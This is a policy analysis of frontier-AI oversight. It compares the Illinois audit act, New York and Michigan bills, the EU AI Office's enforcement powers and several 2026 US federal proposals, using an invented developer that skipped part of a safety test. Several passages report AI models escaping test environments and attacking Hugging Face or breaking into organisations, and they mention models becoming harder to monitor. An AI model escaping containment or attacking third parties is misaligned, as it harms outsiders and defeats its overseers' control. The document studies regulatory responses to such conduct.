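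The audit also leaves out two important parts of the act: the duty to report critical safety incidents (Section 15) and the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20). The auditor can check what a developer's framework promises about identifying and responding to incidents, but isn't asked to check whether the developer reported them to the state. This omission looks unintentional, because the act lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead only if that rule requires outside audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessments.

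The Illinois bill's rules on auditor independence are weak. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace it after a harsh report. The clause doesn't require accreditation, rotation or re-checks, and doesn't stop an auditor from later taking a job with the developer. Before the experiment, Gujarat's pollution audits had stricter safeguards than these, yet auditors still submitted false readings on a large scale. SB 1047 would have let the state seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, but the Illinois bill's penalty section applies only to developers.

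An Illinois audit may also come too late to prevent harm. The act sets a deadline for the developer to publish the report but not for the auditor to finish it. If Larkfield released its half-tested model in March 2028 and its auditor reported in spring 2029, the public might not learn of the lapse until more than a year after the release.

### What changed between the veto and the Illinois act

By 2026, requiring audits was a much smaller step than in 2024, when the audit duty came with a duty of reasonable care, a shutdown requirement and new rules for companies that rent out computing power. Illinois legislators added audits to rules that large developers already had to follow in California and would soon have to follow in New York. A developer that publishes a framework and keeps proper records has done much of the preparation for a compliance audit.

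The industry was also divided. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, according to NYU Stern. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They argued that compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

The trade groups were right about the state of the auditing profession, but that was a better reason to delay audits than to have none. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing of the law and the start of the audit duty. Specialists also have more reason to develop methods and train auditors once a law guarantees them clients. The trade groups' argument is strongest against audits of adequacy, which Illinois mostly avoided.

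OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the bill because they already worked with outside evaluators, so the new duty would add little to what they already did while also binding less careful competitors. This is a guess about their motives, but their support made it harder to argue that audits would be unworkable for the companies subject to them.

Illinois politics also helped. The Daily Herald reported that before signing the bill, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests". In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor calls the law bipartisan. Illinois has fewer leading AI companies than California, so threats to leave would have mattered less.

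Events in spring 2026 may have made Illinois legislators more willing to act. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and CSIS reports that even the White House, which generally opposed AI regulation, briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before release. The Illinois Senate voted about a month later. The timing doesn't prove that these events led to the vote, and California and New York offer no comparison because neither had a frontier AI bill awaiting its governor's signature that spring.

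### New York's office and the fees that fund it

New York dropped the audit duty but created an office to administer its law. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to sign declarations about their cybersecurity. Large developers must file disclosures with the office, name contacts for officials, and pay assessments that cover the scheme's running costs, according to Cooley.

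Illinois copied this arrangement but gave the job to its emergency management agency. Each large developer must pay a proportional share of the agency's estimated costs for the year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The agency could therefore hire specialists without competing with schools and hospitals for tax money, though the legislature would still have to allow the hiring.

The Illinois agency must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosures. This partly avoids a problem with New York City's audits of hiring software, where outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law or exempt. In Illinois, anyone will be able to see that a listed developer owes an audit report, but a company that wrongly decided it was exempt wouldn't be on the list.

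### The pending New York bill

New York Senate bill *S. 10373*, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on May 15, 2026, would restore audits to New York's law and give the office a role in supervising them. It would avoid several weaknesses of the Illinois act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois act | New York S. 10373 (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor judge? | All the main safety duties, including reasonable care | Compliance with the framework and the other duties in Section 10 | Compliance with the framework, redactions, and whether the developer's statements match the findings |
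| Who writes the audit rules? | A state agency, with the Board's approval | Nobody in particular | New York's office |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, but only from an accredited list from 2029 |
| Can officials see the unredacted report? | Yes, the attorney general can | No explicit right | Yes, the office and the attorney general can |
| What does the public see? | A redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary |

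The auditor would have to point out where a framework needs more clarity or detail. If Larkfield had promised only to "consider biological risks as appropriate", it might still pass, but the auditor would have to record that the promise was too vague to check. This seems like a good compromise while there is no agreed standard for adequacy.

The auditor, not the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report. By July 2028 the office would have to write rules on accreditation, the access that developers must provide and the minimum contents of a report. It would review its rules every year. It could also ban an auditor's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave the auditor.

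Illinois has the better publication rule, because a redacted report lets outsiders judge the auditor's methods and a summary may not. New York would still let developers choose and pay their auditors, though the office could withdraw accreditation from an auditor that was too lenient.

### Other proposals in Michigan and California

Michigan's HB 4668 would also require outside audits. According to CSIS, it covers developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million for all their models over the previous 12 months. This spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which Illinois's revenue test would miss. But CSIS thinks legislators could still remove the audit requirement, as they did in California, and the bill isn't close to passing. Both the Michigan and New York bills will lapse unless they pass before the states' two-year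 legislative sessions end this winter, so their sponsors will probably have to start again in 2027.

California lawmakers took up audits again in December 2026, when they introduced the Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

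The political climate had changed a lot since the veto. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) counted more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day and reported that Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, both backed new rules. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi attributed the mood partly to falling public trust and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A federal law could still override some of the proposals.

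Stationing auditors inside a company would address the delay in the Illinois scheme. An auditor at Larkfield in the week of the launch could have noticed the 120 missing tasks while there was still time to run them. Whether this would have stopped the release depends on what the auditor could do next, such as alerting an official with the power to intervene.

An auditor who works alongside the same staff every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them, so it matters even more who employs the auditor. The early reports differ on this, with Washenko describing third-party auditors and Focal News referring to state evaluators. If Larkfield hired the auditors itself, it would have the same influence over them as over a yearly auditor, and daily contact could add to that influence.

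## How does the European Union's AI Office enforce its rules?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is an early example of a specialised regulator for general-purpose models. It has its own technical staff and the legal power to demand documents, test models and seek their withdrawal. Since those powers began in August 2026, it is publicly known to have used only the mildest, requesting information.

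### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market a "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider that knows it is developing such a model must notify the Commission.

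The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a provider can contest this. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties attached to such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. They were probably right to do so, since a small office supervising hundreds of models can't look closely at the few most dangerous ones.

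### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 says little about how to evaluate a model or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to comply. Signing is optional, and a provider can show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Like the American state laws, the Code's safety chapter centres on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. But the framework has to be "state-of-the-art", and the company must justify the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add protections and assess the model again. The AI Office receives a report on each model.

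The Code therefore gives officials some basis for judging whether a framework is adequate. Larkfield's 200 textbook questions about biology would probably be inadequate, because under the Code, evaluators should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.

The Code isn't law, however, so the Commission would have to show that Larkfield breached the AI Act by skipping the test. In California, by contrast, Larkfield breaks the law by breaking its own framework.

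Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent.

### The rule on external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to the company's own tests. This is much stronger than California's rule, which only makes a developer disclose how much it used outside evaluators. But the outsiders evaluate the model and don't audit the company, so they might not find out that Larkfield had skipped its own test.

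Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they test for.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, and there must be no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

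- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, and a clearly more capable flagship shouldn't qualify. Its weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself. Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one is much more dangerous, and the third condition excludes the more dangerous one only if the company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that it poses a greater risk.

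The second exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the Code's definition of independence rules some of them out. An evaluator must have no financial dependence on the company, so one that gets a fifth of its income from Larkfield might not qualify. A strict definition is right in principle, but it makes the exception easier to use. It would be better if a company that couldn't find an evaluator had to ask the AI Office to nominate one. The Code currently offers the Office's help only to smaller companies.

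### Does the rule go beyond the Act?

During the drafting, industry critics objected that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond what the Act requires, and Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the Code as a whole. The Act's text gives the objection some support. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model but doesn't say outsiders must do it. The Act's introductory recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which suggests internal testing can sometimes be enough.

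Yoshua Bengio replied that companies shouldn't grade their own homework. This is a good reason to want the rule, but it doesn't answer the legal objection. A better answer is that the Code is voluntary, so it can recommend more than the Act requires. The drafters also made some concessions. The first draft, The Decoder reported, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester.

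Because the rule is voluntary, the companies most opposed to outside evaluation can avoid it by not signing. The Office can still ask Meta, which didn't sign, how it complies with Article 55, but it can't hold Meta to Appendix 3.5.

### The powers in order

| Power | What it allows | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The Office can demand documents and answers by a deadline | It has to state its purpose |
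| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | The information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Demand measures (Article 93) | The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
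| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The Commission can ask the provider to limit sales or take the model off the market | The Commission has described this as a step for extreme cases |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company | The breach was intentional or negligent |

These powers would suit Larkfield's case well. The Office could ask for the log of the biological weapons test and learn that staff had run 180 of the 300 tasks. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing a request or giving a misleading answer can by itself lead to a fine. If the log left doubts about the model, the Office could run the other 120 tasks. No American state gives an official an equivalent set of powers over frontier models.

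The power to have a model withdrawn may be weaker than it sounds. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes it as "requesting" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act's penalty for refusing is a fine. Suppose Larkfield makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal about eight weeks of its EU sales, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the fine to a long withdrawal. Few large companies would defy the Commission so openly, but the threat of withdrawal depends partly on that reluctance.

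The Office also gets information from sources other than the providers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89. In late November 2025, the Office opened a confidential whistleblower channel that accepts anonymous reports from employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. California's specific whistleblower protections cover a much narrower group. But a reporting channel doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation, and a Larkfield biologist working in San Francisco might get little help from European employment law.

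### What changed in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2 as planned, despite a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The package delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still being negotiated, also concluded that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

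### The first four months of enforcement

In the year before it gained enforcement powers, the Office discussed providers' risk assessments with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers these talks and treats its formal powers as a fallback.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty, with one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency.

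By then the Office had two serious incidents to deal with. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, based on an AFP story).

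In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests also covered external evaluation, so the Office may be checking how companies apply Appendix 3.5. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

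In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced any model evaluation, order or fine under these rules.

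The AI Office used its powers three weeks after gaining them, which is quick for a new regulator, but the next steps may be much slower. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening a case under the Digital Services Act, and a leading AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

The Office also needs to learn about incidents promptly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story with a headline reporting that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

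### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The two incidents are a difficult first case because the Act exempts research activities and both happened during tests. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Code's safety chapter helps the Commission here, because it says that providers should manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But a voluntary code can't extend a statute, so a court could find that the companies fell short of the Code without breaking the law.

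If the exemption covers everything a developer does with a model before selling it, the Office couldn't act on some of the most serious risks until the model was on the market. The American state laws are clearer on this point, because they expressly require large developers to address risks from internal use.

### Staff and technical capacity

A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Soares reports that the Commission had proposed another 38 posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Associated Press reported, less precisely, that 38 more staff were joining.

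The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. If the 38 safety staff did nothing but supervise 15 providers, each provider would have about two and a half people. METR needed about that many people for 11 weeks just to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Office could therefore investigate one or two developers thoroughly, but not all of them at once. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems right.

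The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. They can help the Office decide what to ask, but the panel is part-time and can't read thousands of pages of test logs.

Pay and hiring rules may limit the Office as much as the number of posts does. The drafters praised its existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody free to track frontier AI developments. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

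Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the Office's technical work, because it hasn't published an evaluation of a model and the replies to its requests are confidential. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, identified the more basic problem that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office rejected OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents as insufficient, which suggests that it reads what it receives critically, but it would need more access and more people to find a false number in a well-written report.

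### Political pressure

The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and wants more investment in European AI. Even the Lead Scientific Adviser's role covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing.

Most leading developers are American, so strong enforcement can easily lead to a trade dispute. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups responded by urging the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve".

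The Commission started using its enforcement powers a few weeks later and took a tougher public tone in September. This is mildly encouraging, but letters asking for information carry little political risk. A fine on OpenAI or a request to withdraw one of its models would be a much better test. There is no public evidence that American pressure has delayed either, and four months is too short to conclude much from the absence of both.

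## How would the federal proposals of 2026 divide the work?

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but its members had proposed several. Most of the proposals put the Commerce Department in charge and would let the government stop a sufficiently dangerous model. They differ on whether officials should write binding safety standards, who should examine developers, and whether developers need permission before releasing a model. Under a voluntary White House accord, developers are also supposed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

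### How the FRONTIER Act began

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed bill introduced by July. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on June 4. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the draft was 269 pages long and that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

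According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have put CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, in charge of licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs). Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an IVO to check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years, and could have paid technical experts above the normal government pay scale.

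The FRONTIER Act keeps the core of this plan but gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It leaves out the $100 million and the draft's whistleblower protections. The sponsors may have meant to pass those parts separately, but without them the Under Secretary would have many new duties, no dedicated budget beyond registration fees, and less help from employees in finding breaches.

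### Which developers would have to do what?

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the Under Secretary |
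| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that the Illinois act's revenue test misses. A start-up with $30 million in yearly sales and billions of dollars from investors to spend would count as large. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending conditions, so a company with no revenue would avoid the audit however much it spent.

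The Under Secretary could raise all these thresholds, including the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, but couldn't lower them. This seems like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 4% of that in three years. The law would then not cover new models as capable as the ones it was written for.

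### Audits for compliance, IVOs for adequacy

The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, so the developer chooses its own auditor, who needs no licence.

The main improvement is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those rules required specific promises, Larkfield, the invented developer, could no longer promise just to "consider biological risks as appropriate". The Under Secretary would also see more than officials in Illinois, since a developer that redacts a published document has to send over the unredacted copy. (Another clause gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report, so the drafting needs some work.)

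IVOs would assess whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the process would work like this:

1. An organisation applies for a licence and proposes its own tests and methods. The Under Secretary has to find that these are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models that the developer uses only internally.
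3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

Sending the report to both at once is a good rule, because Larkfield couldn't negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.

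The standard an IVO must apply is more worrying. It has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and size. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Most people would probably not accept a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale, especially if the benefits went to Larkfield's customers and the harm fell on strangers. The calculation also depends on a forecast of the benefits, and Larkfield would offer an optimistic one. A safer rule would cap the probability of the worst outcomes, though that probability would still be hard to estimate.

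The bill is also vague about what happens after an unfavorable report. A developer can be fined for refusing access or failing to respond, but the text doesn't expressly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Larkfield could apparently reply that it intended to do very little, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap. Otherwise, officials could step in only when the risk was imminent.

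The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This clause should make IVOs more candid by giving them a reason to put problems in writing. That partly offsets their reason to please the developers that hire them.

It might be a long time before any of this happened. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay it indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

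### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. An unfinished test wouldn't normally meet this standard. Federal and participating state attorneys general could seek an injunction to make Larkfield follow its framework, which would be the better remedy for its original breach.

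Suppose an IVO then runs the missing part of Larkfield's test and finds that the model can guide a novice through making a weapon. The IVO has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving Larkfield a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lapses after 45 days at most. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists.

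A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order is issued, unless it argues that the law is unconstitutional. A company with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $185 million a day could lose over $8 billion before a judge considered the evidence, if an order took all its models offline for 45 days. That is a serious risk, but the Secretary could limit an order to particular uses, customers or missing safeguards, and would usually have little reason to shut everything down.

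Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is small next to $185 million of daily revenue, so the fine alone might not persuade a developer to comply. The criminal penalty is much stronger, because anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it could prevent a quick response to a danger the procedure doesn't fit. Such cases should be rare because the Secretary's power is broad.

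### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Much of the criticism of the June draft concerned preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law that specifically targeted AI model development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026) that it would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

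In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

The July bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the draft. States couldn't impose new substantive duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws such as those on consumer protection. Whistleblower protections aren't among the barred subjects, so those in California and Illinois would probably survive. But the bill's preemption has no end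 date, while the draft's does.

The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The aim is reasonable, but the state rules differ less than the word "patchwork" implies. The three state laws share most of their wording, so a developer that complies with the Illinois act has done most of what California and New York require.

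The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the current state laws in some respects. Its fines grow by the day, it has someone assess adequacy, and it lets an official stop a model. But it is weaker on false statements. California bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the Act penalises them only in the report that accompanies a model, the registration statement, and the report that a very large developer sends the Under Secretary after an IVO's assessment.

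The greater harm would come from blocking laws that states haven't passed yet. California's proposed Assure Act, which would place auditors inside AI companies, clearly falls under the second barred subject. The states have also moved much faster than Congress, and it seems unwise to stop them permanently and rely on a scheme nobody has tried.

The preemption clause also has no delayed start, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. California might therefore be unable to enforce SB 53's framework rules for up to a year before federal ones took effect. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state rule stand until the matching federal one takes effect.

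### The stronger bills of December 2026

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

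That last point is a reversal for the FRONTIER Act, and it may be why Obernolte isn't formally Trahan's partner on the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the least prescriptive of the three because it still has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three proposals, and it is the only one with backing from both parties. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

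In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy says developers should "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used, and values the room the bill leaves for Utah's own safeguards.

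Developers can't choose or dismiss government evaluators. Larkfield's skipped test would also be hard to hide from an evaluator in the building. But finding enough evaluators to be in every company before every internal launch is difficult. The EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to do this, has only 38 people working on AI safety.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

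Limits on inputs such as computing power look more practical than limits on how fast models improve, because computing power is much easier to measure. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and a legal limit on the rate of improvement would have the same problem.

Another part of the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors seem to have in mind cases like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

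Hashim and colleagues consider delay the bill's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. That is a long time in AI, as they say, but an agency would need some of it to hire evaluators and write standards. The bill could apply to the two or three largest developers first.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing regime in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the evaluations. Schiff had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he argued that the law should require every company to have them.

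Approval before release would suit Larkfield's case, because the company would have to show a finished test before selling anything. It would do less about a model that a developer never releases. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and a rule that covered only releases wouldn't have applied at that stage. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal use are better aimed at such incidents.

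### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing a year earlier, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models, and would fine developers that don't comply at least $1 million a day.

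Reports differ on whether the bill would require a model to pass safety tests or only to undergo them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes safety criteria that a model must meet before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a duty to submit models for testing. The second reading fits the bill's stated purpose better, because the programme in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to give Congress the evidence it needs to design oversight later.

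Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include standards, licensing or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports the bill partly because it takes superintelligence seriously, to the point of asking the department to consider nationalisation. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.)

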